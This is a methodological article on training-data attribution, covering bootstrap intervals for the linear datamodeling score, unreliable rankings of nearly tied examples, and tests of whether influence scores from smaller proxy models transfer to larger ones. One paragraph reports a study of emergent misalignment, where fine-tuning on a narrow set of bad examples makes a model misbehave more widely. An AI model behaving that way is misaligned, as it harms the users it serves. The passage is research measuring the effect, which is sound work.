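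Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, report 95% bootstrap intervals that account for "the randomness in subset selection". They tested whether more accurate approximations of the Hessian give better influence scores, using small networks trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits. For each setting they trained 50 models on each of 100 subsets and used 179 test images as targets. More accurate approximations generally had a higher LDS, but the intervals were fairly wide for deep networks and for those trained only briefly. Using 50 seeds per subset removes most of the training noise but does not reduce the error from having only 100 subsets. The same 5,000 retrainings could have covered 500 subsets with ten seeds each. For a target with a correlation of 0.4, this would cut the error due to the choice of subsets from 0.084 to 0.038, but would slightly increase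 attenuation.

Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) give the clearest example of the procedure in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*. Their method compresses stored training gradients to one bit per coordinate, and they tested it on GPT-2 with 100 published half-size subsets and their retraining losses. They resampled the subsets 1,000 times, recalculated the LDS averaged over targets each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Each resample keeps all the targets together, so the interval includes the errors they share. It does not cover scorer noise, such as the variation between random projections in three of the competing methods, because each GPT-2 configuration used only one draw of the projection.

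Heo and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked training examples and retrained GPT-2 with five seeds. The error bars for that test show the standard deviation between seeds, calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by five instead of four, so the standard error of the mean is half as large as the bars. The bars cover only training noise, since every run used the same ranking and the same 50 blocks of validation text.

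The right unit to resample is less obvious when the result compares many scorers. Heo and colleagues found that scorers whose rankings were closer to EK-FAC's also had a higher LDS. Across 28 configurations, the Spearman correlation with the LDS was 0.95 for agreement on the top 20 examples and 0.84 for agreement on the whole ranking. But 25 of the 28 are compression methods tested at five storage sizes, so many are versions of the same method. Resampling the configurations individually would make the correlations look more certain than they are. Resampling whole methods would be more appropriate, although the interval would be rough with so few methods.

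### Resampling the difference between two scorers

As in the earlier example with five seeds, separate intervals make the difference between two scorers look less certain than it is when both were tested on the same retrained models. Suppose scorer A has an LDS of 0.42 and scorer B has 0.40, each with a standard error of 0.027. If the errors were independent, the difference of 0.02 would have a standard error of 0.038, too large to tell the scorers apart. If the errors correlate at 0.95 because both scorers were tested on the same subsets, the standard error of the difference is 0.027 × √(2 × 0.05), or about 0.009, and its 95% interval is about 0.003 to 0.037.

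It is better to resample the difference directly, which requires no assumption about the correlation:

1. Draw 100 subsets with replacement from the original 100.
2. Calculate both scorers' LDS on this draw, using all the targets, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) pairs its data similarly in a test of language models. Each resample redraws the questions and keeps together all the answers to a question, across models and conditions. As the paper notes, its intervals do not include variation between runs of the models. An interval for an LDS difference based on one run of each scorer likewise leaves out variation between runs of the scorers.

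Heo and colleagues used the same subsets and losses for every method, so anyone with the scores could compute paired intervals without any new training. Papers could easily publish these intervals for their main comparisons, and readers would not have to guess from overlapping error bars whether two methods differ.

### Ranks of nearly tied examples

Researchers might also want an interval for the rank of one training example, to show whether it belongs in the top 100. Hall and Miller (2009) prove in *Using the Bootstrap to Quantify the Authority of an Empirical Ranking* that the obvious bootstrap method fails when items are tied or nearly tied. That method repeatedly resamples the scorer's runs, averages the scores, and ranks the examples.

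Suppose two training examples have exactly the same true effect, so either is equally likely to rank first in a new set of runs. Their observed average scores still differ by chance, and the bootstrap adds new noise around this observed difference instead of around zero. If the observed difference is z standard errors, the bootstrap probability that the first example ranks higher is Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Across sets of runs, this probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It is above 0.95 or below 0.05 in one case in ten, although the correct probability is 0.5. More runs do not help, because the observed difference and the bootstrap noise shrink at the same rate.

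Hall and Miller give a case with five tied items, where each item's rank should average 3 with a variance of 2. If one item's estimate is one standard error too high and the others are exactly right, the bootstrap gives that item an average rank of 1.95 with a variance of 1.4, so the average is biased and the variance is too small.

Nearly tied scores are normal in data attribution because most training examples have almost no effect on a given target. If 9,900 examples have no effect and their scores have independent noise, one that happens to score two standard errors above zero will rank about 225th. Its bootstrap interval runs from about rank 25 to rank 4,840, which seems to show that it belongs in the top half. In a new set of runs it could land anywhere, and the correct 95% range is about 250 to 9,650.

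One remedy, the m-out-of-n bootstrap, draws resamples of size m instead of n, which multiplies z by √(m/n). With resamples a tenth of the full size, the probability for two tied examples usually stays between 0.27 and 0.73, much closer to 0.5. But the method is also less sensitive to real differences. Two examples three standard errors apart would typically get a probability of 0.83 instead of 0.999. Hall and Miller applied the method to a ranking of 75 Australian schools by exam results. The ordinary 95% intervals were more than 14 places wide on average, and resamples of 35.5% of the exams made them 58% wider. The method is hard to apply to an attribution ensemble with ten runs, because the theory requires m to be large but much smaller than n.

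Another remedy is to use the bootstrap on the differences between items instead of on their ranks. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) finds simultaneous intervals for all these differences, which remain valid however many ties there are. An example's best possible rank is then one more than the number of examples clearly above it, and its worst is the total number of examples minus the number clearly below it. If one of six examples is clearly above the other five, and those five cannot be separated, the first has rank 1 and each of the others could have any rank from 2 to 6. For most attribution rankings, this would give a few definite positions at the top and a very wide range for nearly everything else. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against bootstrap methods for ranks altogether.

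Even the top positions in a ranking can be unreliable. Hall and Miller ranked 6,319 genes by their association with a response, using only 30 observations. They concluded that if the experiment were repeated, the top gene would probably fall outside the top 20, even if its own measured association were just as strong. With so many other genes, some would rank higher by chance. An attribution ensemble also has few runs and thousands of training examples, so the highest-ranked training example for a target may drop in the same way when someone reruns the scorer.

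Resampling runs also distorts the rank correlation between two scorers. Suppose their true correlation is 0.8 and each ensemble's average scores are half signal and half noise, so the observed correlation is 0.40. Each bootstrap average contains the original noise plus about the same amount of new noise, which lowers the reliability from 1/2 to 1/3 and the correlation to about 0.27. With tens of thousands of training examples, the resampled correlations may vary so little that the 95% interval lies entirely below 0.40, the value it is meant to describe. Splitting 20 runs of each scorer into four separate batches of five avoids the added noise and gives four independent estimates, although each has the lower reliability of a five-run ensemble.

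## Comparing scorers computed on different models

Calculating attribution scores on a very large model takes a lot of compute, and outsiders often have no access to its parameters. Researchers therefore use a proxy model, usually a smaller one, and treat its scores as if they came from the model they care about. There are three ways to check whether this works.

### Three designs

In the table, A is the proxy and B is the model that A's scores stand in for.

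| Design | Quantities compared | What the models must share | What a high value shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score correlation | A's scores and B's scores | Training examples and targets | The two scorers agree |
| Cross-model LDS | Sums of A's scores and outputs of B retrained on subsets | The training set that the subsets come from | A's scores predict how B responds to changes in the data |
| Output correlation | Outputs of A and B after training on each of several datasets | The series of datasets | The two models respond alike to these changes |

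The first two designs need a shared set of training examples. A researcher can't add up A's scores over one of B's training subsets unless A has scored every example in it. The third design needs no scores, and its datasets don't have to share any examples as long as both models train on every dataset.

Only the cross-model LDS tests a proxy directly. Two scorers can agree and both be wrong, and a poor scorer remains poor even if the two models respond to data in the same way. Suppose the outputs of A and B correlate at 0.95 across training subsets. The earlier limits on three correlations imply that if A's scores predict A's outputs with a correlation of 0.9, they must predict B's with a correlation between 0.72 and 0.99. If they predict A's outputs at only 0.2, the range for B is −0.12 to 0.50, so even a very high output correlation does not guarantee that a weak scorer's predictions will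 correlate positively with B's outputs.

Schoenegger and Roth found that attribution methods group similarly on different base models, but they compared methods within each model, so their finding doesn't answer this question either.

### Ten datasets and many model sizes

Khaddaj and colleagues used output correlation to compare language models of different sizes. Their reference model had 760 million parameters, and the proxies had 40 million to 760 million. The smallest proxy had 1/19 of the reference model's parameters but used only 1/370 of the compute, because smaller models also trained on less text.

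Khaddaj and colleagues trained one model of each size on each of ten datasets. Six came from different sources: a general web mixture, books, Wikipedia, Markdown code and two collections of scientific papers. Algorithms selected the other four, three to improve performance on particular tasks and one to make it worse. For each of six test sets, they correlated a proxy's ten losses with the reference model's ten.

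The correlations were generally high, including for a proxy that used 175 times less compute (85 times less, according to the appendix). They were highest for proxies closest in size to the reference model. The 40-million-parameter proxies had high correlations on four test sets but lower ones on SQuAD (questions about a passage of text) and TriviaQA (trivia questions).

A proxy can be informative about a task it performs poorly on. On HellaSwag and COPA, two multiple-choice tests of common sense, small proxies answered no better than chance, but their losses still correlated highly with the reference model's. The probability a model assigns to the right answer can change with the training data even if that answer never becomes its top choice.

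Attribution usually concerns single outputs, where the two models agreed less consistently. Their losses correlated highly on the great majority of individual HellaSwag examples, but less well on individual SQuAD examples. Training noise may explain some of the weaker agreement, since each model size was trained only once on each dataset, and averaging over a whole test set removes noise that remains in a single example.

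### Why very different datasets make agreement easy

A model trained on Markdown code and one trained on books will have very different losses on almost any test. Differences this large can keep the correlation high even when the losses are noisy. Suppose two models respond to data in the same way, but training noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 affects each model's loss. The observed correlation is 0.998 if the datasets shift the loss with a standard deviation of 0.5, but falls to 0.5 if they shift it with a standard deviation of 0.02.

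One unusual dataset can also produce most of a correlation. If two models' losses are uncorrelated across nine datasets, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, but both are higher by 1 on the tenth, the correlation across all ten is about 0.91. Even without such an outlier, the usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.9 from ten datasets runs from 0.62 to 0.98.

Khaddaj and colleagues tried smaller changes with image networks on CIFAR-10. For four randomly chosen test images, they removed various parts of the training set and averaged over eight models for each version. The margins of a small network were linearly related to those of a network with 64 times as many parameters. Some versions removed up to 10% of the training images, either at random or from among those most or least relevant to the test image. Others removed 25% to 75% of the images in the test image's own class,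 a large change that could account for much of the linear relationship. The result is encouraging but covers only four test images.

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides a harder test with 23 language-model training datasets, many of which differ only slightly. Six are the same large corpus with one source left out, six mix higher- and lower-quality web text in different proportions, and four are versions of one dataset with stricter or looser rules against repetition. Wang and colleagues ranked the datasets by validation loss and compared the ranking from each proxy model, which had 70 to 125 million parameters, with the ranking from a larger GPT-2 model.

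At standard learning rates, the Spearman correlations were below 0.75, and on many kinds of text they were close to zero or negative. When the proxies' learning rate was below 0.0001, the correlations were above 0.92 for all three proxy architectures. Training the large model only on the few datasets that a proxy trained at a standard learning rate ranked highest could give a validation loss more than 0.25 above the best available.

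The explanation comes from a single training step with learning rate η. The validation loss changes by approximately

−η × (g_val · g) + (η²/2) × gᵀHg,

where g_val is the gradient of the validation loss, g is the gradient on the training data, and H is the Hessian of the validation loss. Suppose g_val · g is 1.0 for dataset 1 and 0.8 for dataset 2, and gᵀHg is 6 and 1. With η = 0.01, the loss falls by 0.0097 on dataset 1 and 0.0080 on dataset 2. With η = 0.1, it falls by 0.070 and 0.075, so the order reverses. A small learning rate leaves mainly the first term, which is the same gradient product that Grad-Dot computes. Wang and colleagues find that this term ranks datasets similarly across model sizes. They also prove for a simplified type of network that, with enough width and a small enough learning rate, the ranking matches the one in the limit of infinite width.

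The lower correlations at standard learning rates are due partly to the smaller differences between datasets and partly to how the models were tuned. Wang and colleagues tuned the large model's training settings separately for each dataset, whereas Khaddaj and colleagues used fixed settings. Still, the results show that agreement between two model sizes depends on the models' training as well as their size. The results concern whole datasets, so they don't establish that scores for individual training examples transfer.

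### An LDS that barely falls

Khaddaj and colleagues used the cross-model LDS to evaluate scores for individual examples on image networks. They computed TRAK scores on networks of different widths, using eight trained models per width, and tested each set of scores against the outputs of retrained copies of the widest network. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the widest network's own scores gave an LDS of 0.21, and the scores from every narrower proxy gave at least 0.19. They describe the smallest proxy as 1,000 times smaller than the widest network, but their parameter counts give a ratio of about 750. On CIFAR-10, the LDS dropped sharply only for proxies more than 1,000 times smaller than the reference network.

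They left out TRAK's probability factor, which comes out as zero for many training examples when a model is very confident. This change matters for comparing sizes. It did not lower the LDS and often raised it.

The flat LDS supports using these proxies with TRAK, but it doesn't show that small and large networks respond to data similarly. A correlation of 0.2 corresponds to only 4% of the variance in the large network's outputs. TRAK might detect the same simple pattern at every width, such as similar images of the same class helping each other. If that pattern accounts for the 4%, every proxy would have an LDS of 0.2, whether the other 96% was common to all widths or completely different. A more accurate scorer might show a large drop in LDS.

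Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge this, attributing the low values to the limits of current scorers and to training noise. They note that better scorers could behave differently across model sizes. An easy check would be to compute the LDS of a similarity score that uses neither network. If that LDS were also close to 0.19, the flat curve would be weak evidence about the effect of model size.

Using a smaller proxy model also reduces the total compute for attribution by less than it reduces training compute. In the language models that Khaddaj and colleagues used to select training data, going from 760 million to 125 million parameters reduced training compute 34-fold but total attribution compute only about 6-fold. Most of the attribution compute goes to calculating and compressing gradients for 80 million candidate texts, and this compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters.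 Compared with random data, the selected data improved the 760-million-parameter model on SQuAD and on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test. The benefit began to shrink when the proxy's training used about four times less compute.

### Proxies with a different architecture

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, 2025) considered outsiders who have the training data but not the model. They computed TRAK scores on many proxy models and tested them against 50 retrained versions of each target model: an image network, a music generator and GPT-2. The first row for each target model shows scores from the same type of model as a reference.

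| Target model | Proxy | Size relative to target model | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-9 | 1 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9 | Wider ResNet-9 | 1.57 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9 | Smaller ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-9 | Deeper ResNet-9 | 2.28 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-9 | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-9 | Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.10 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 6 layers | 1 | 0.46 |
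| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 1 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 | TinyStories-GPT2 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a similar architecture matters more than a similar size. TinyResNet, with 1.5% of the parameters, did twice as well as ResNet-18, which is larger than the target model. But ResNet-18 is also a residual network, so being in the same broad family is not enough. In the music experiment, adding three layers to the same architecture did far more harm than removing three.

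The table also doesn't show how well TRAK predicts each proxy's own outputs. TRAK may work badly on this ResNet-18, in which case its scores would predict poorly for any model, including ResNet-18 itself. Retraining ResNet-18 on the same 50 subsets would distinguish this problem from a poor match between ResNet-18 and the target model.

Zhang and colleagues trained some proxies to imitate the target model's output probabilities, a technique called distillation. This did little to improve the LDS, which changed by 0.03 or less in every case and sometimes fell. The proxies' outputs did become more like the target model's, but models with similar outputs can still have different gradients.

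The most surprising result is that scores from the original GPT-2, before any fine-tuning on the Wikipedia text, had a higher LDS against the fine-tuned model's retrained outputs (0.18) than the fine-tuned model's own scores did (0.16). A proxy can therefore match the same-model reference without having learned the same things from the data. This strengthens the case that a flat LDS reflects a limit of the scorer.

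Zhang and colleagues add that the LDS can't show whether a proxy explains one particular trained model, such as the one a company has deployed.

### Transfer between language models

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang et al., 2026) compared EK-FAC rankings of the same 64,000 fine-tuning examples, computed on four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The examples were ranked by their influence on abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The rankings from the two OLMo2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, shared 41.5% of their 1,600 highest-ranked examples and 49.5% of their 1,600 lowest-ranked, compared with 2.5% expected by chance.

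Without repeated runs of each model, it is unclear how close these overlaps are to the maximum that scorer noise allows.

The sign of influence was also less consistent for Gemma3-4B. Between 12.5% and 15.2% of its lowest-ranked examples were among the highest-ranked examples for each of the other models. Using another model's ranking to remove harmful examples from Gemma's training data would therefore keep some that are harmful according to Gemma's own ranking.

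Luo and colleagues then used the OLMo2-1B ranking to choose examples for the other three models. They replaced the answers in the chosen examples with refusals, or with statements of willingness to comply, and fine-tuned each model again. This generally changed abstention much more than rewriting random examples did. The effect was sometimes weaker and sometimes stronger than when they used each model's own ranking.

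This is evidence that a small model can find good places to edit the data, but it isn't a test of counterfactual agreement. Luo and colleagues also tried deleting the chosen examples or doubling their weight, which is closer to what influence functions predict. The effects were weak and inconsistent, even when the examples came from a model's own ranking. Many of the chosen examples involve unanswerable questions, so the topic may be part of what transfers. Teaching a model to refuse such questions should affect abstention even if the original answers had little influence.

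*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) tests removal instead. It studies emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave more widely, and measures the difference between removing the most influential 20% of examples and removing the least influential 20%. Scores transferred between model families, but a model's own scores generally worked best. Within the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, transfer was stronger in one direction than the other and had no simple relation to size.

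Score correlation can't reveal this asymmetry, because the correlation of A's scores with B's is the same as that of B's with A's. If two models' scores correlate at 0.6, one model could be a good proxy for the other but not the reverse, for instance if one model's scores are much more accurate. Only a test against each model's retrained outputs would show which model is the better proxy.

### Proxies built from the target model

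Researchers can also build a proxy by compressing the large model, but ordinary compression, like distillation, can keep outputs similar without keeping scores similar. In *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) first compressed a small four-layer network by replacing each weight matrix with the closest matrix of lower rank. At mild compression, the network's loss stayed about the same, but the Spearman correlation between its TracIn scores and the original network's fell much faster.

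The IProX method instead chooses the low-rank matrices by giving more weight to errors in directions where a layer's inputs are usually large or where the loss is most sensitive to the layer's output. It then trains the compressed model to match the large model's gradients and output probabilities.

IProX was tested by selecting the top 5% of a set of instructions and answers, fine-tuning the large model on the selection, and averaging that model's results on three benchmarks.

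| Large model | Large model's own scores | Smaller model from the same family | IProX, least compressed | IProX, most compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 49.05 | 47.35 | 48.97 | 47.54 |
| Gemma3-4B | 45.16 | 44.12 | 47.06 | 45.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.69 | 63.81 | 65.32 | 64.18 |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.22 | 59.06 | 61.62 | 60.43 |

IProX averaged higher than the smaller model in every case, though by only 0.2 points for the most compressed Llama proxy. For Llama, computing influence took about 90 minutes with the full model and 43 to 51 minutes with IProX, including building the proxy.

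For three of the four large models, the least compressed proxy selected better data than the large model's own scores did. Benchmark accuracy therefore measures something other than agreement with those scores, since no proxy could match them better than they match themselves. Diversity may be one reason for the result, since Chen and colleagues found that for Llama, the IProX proxies selected more varied examples than the smaller off-the-shelf model did. A proxy can be useful for choosing training data even if it can't faithfully replace the large model when explaining that model's outputs.

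### Two models with unequal noise

Comparing A's LDS on its own outputs with B's LDS on its own outputs can be misleading, because training noise lowers the two values by different amounts. Suppose A's noise-to-signal ratio is 3.43 and B's is 0.19, the medians that Vary and colleagues measured for an image network and for BERT. A scorer with a true correlation of 0.5 on both models then has a five-seed LDS of 0.5/√(1 + 3.43/5) = 0.39 on A and 0.5/√(1 + 0.19/5) = 0.49 on B, which makes it appear much better on B.

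The same problem affects tests of transfer. In the next table, each model's scores have a true correlation of 0.50 with that model's outputs and 0.40 with the other model's.

| Scores from | Measured against A's outputs | Measured against B's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Comparing values within a column gives the right answer because both sets of scores are tested against the same retrained outputs, so noise lowers both values by the same factor. The ratio of 0.39 to 0.49 is 0.80, which is the true ratio. Comparing values along the first row wrongly suggests that A's scores predict B's outputs as well as they predict A's.

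Correcting for training noise removes the difference in this example, but the maximum LDS an additive scorer can reach may also differ between the two models. This is another reason to compare scorers within columns.

### A sound comparison

A study that wants to claim that A's scores can replace B's could proceed as follows.

1. Use the same training set, targets and output (such as the margin) for both models.
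2. Run the scorer on at least two independently trained copies of each model. Correlate the repeats to get each scorer's reliability, and correct the correlation between A's and B's scores for it.
3. Draw at least 100 subsets and retrain both models on every one, with two or more seeds each. Use different seeds from those in step 2.
4. Compute the LDS of B's scores against B's outputs, as the reference.
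5. Compute the LDS of A's scores against the same outputs and report it next to the reference.
6. Correct both values for training noise, target by target, before averaging.
7. Resample the subsets to get an interval for the difference between the two values.

Retraining A as well as B in step 3 makes it possible to test transfer in the other direction and to check whether the scorer works on A at all. The retrained models also give the output correlation for the small data changes that matter in attribution, without further training.

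The correction in step 6 holds the scores fixed, so it removes noise in the retrained outputs but leaves scorer noise. Whether to remove scorer noise too depends on the question. Suppose the corrected values are 0.50 for B's scores and 0.40 for A's, with reliabilities of 0.6 for B and 0.9 for A. Someone choosing between these two sets of scores should use the ratio of A's value to B's, which is 0.80. Someone asking how much of B's expected scores A can reproduce should first divide each value by the square root of its reliability, which gives 0.65 for B and 0.42 for A, a ratio of 0.65. The second ratio is lower because B's scores are noisier and would improve more with averaging.

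Two more scorers would make the result easier to interpret. One is a similarity score that uses neither model, and the other is computed on a copy of B that has not trained on the data. If either does as well as A, the test doesn't show that A's scores reflect anything specific to what B learns.

With 100 subsets and two seeds, the procedure requires retraining each model 200 times, which is infeasible for the largest models. Researchers can instead run it on models of different sizes, up to the largest they can retrain, and report how the ratio changes with size. Extrapolating this trend to larger models could fail, as the uneven results across sizes in the Qwen families and the music generator suggest.
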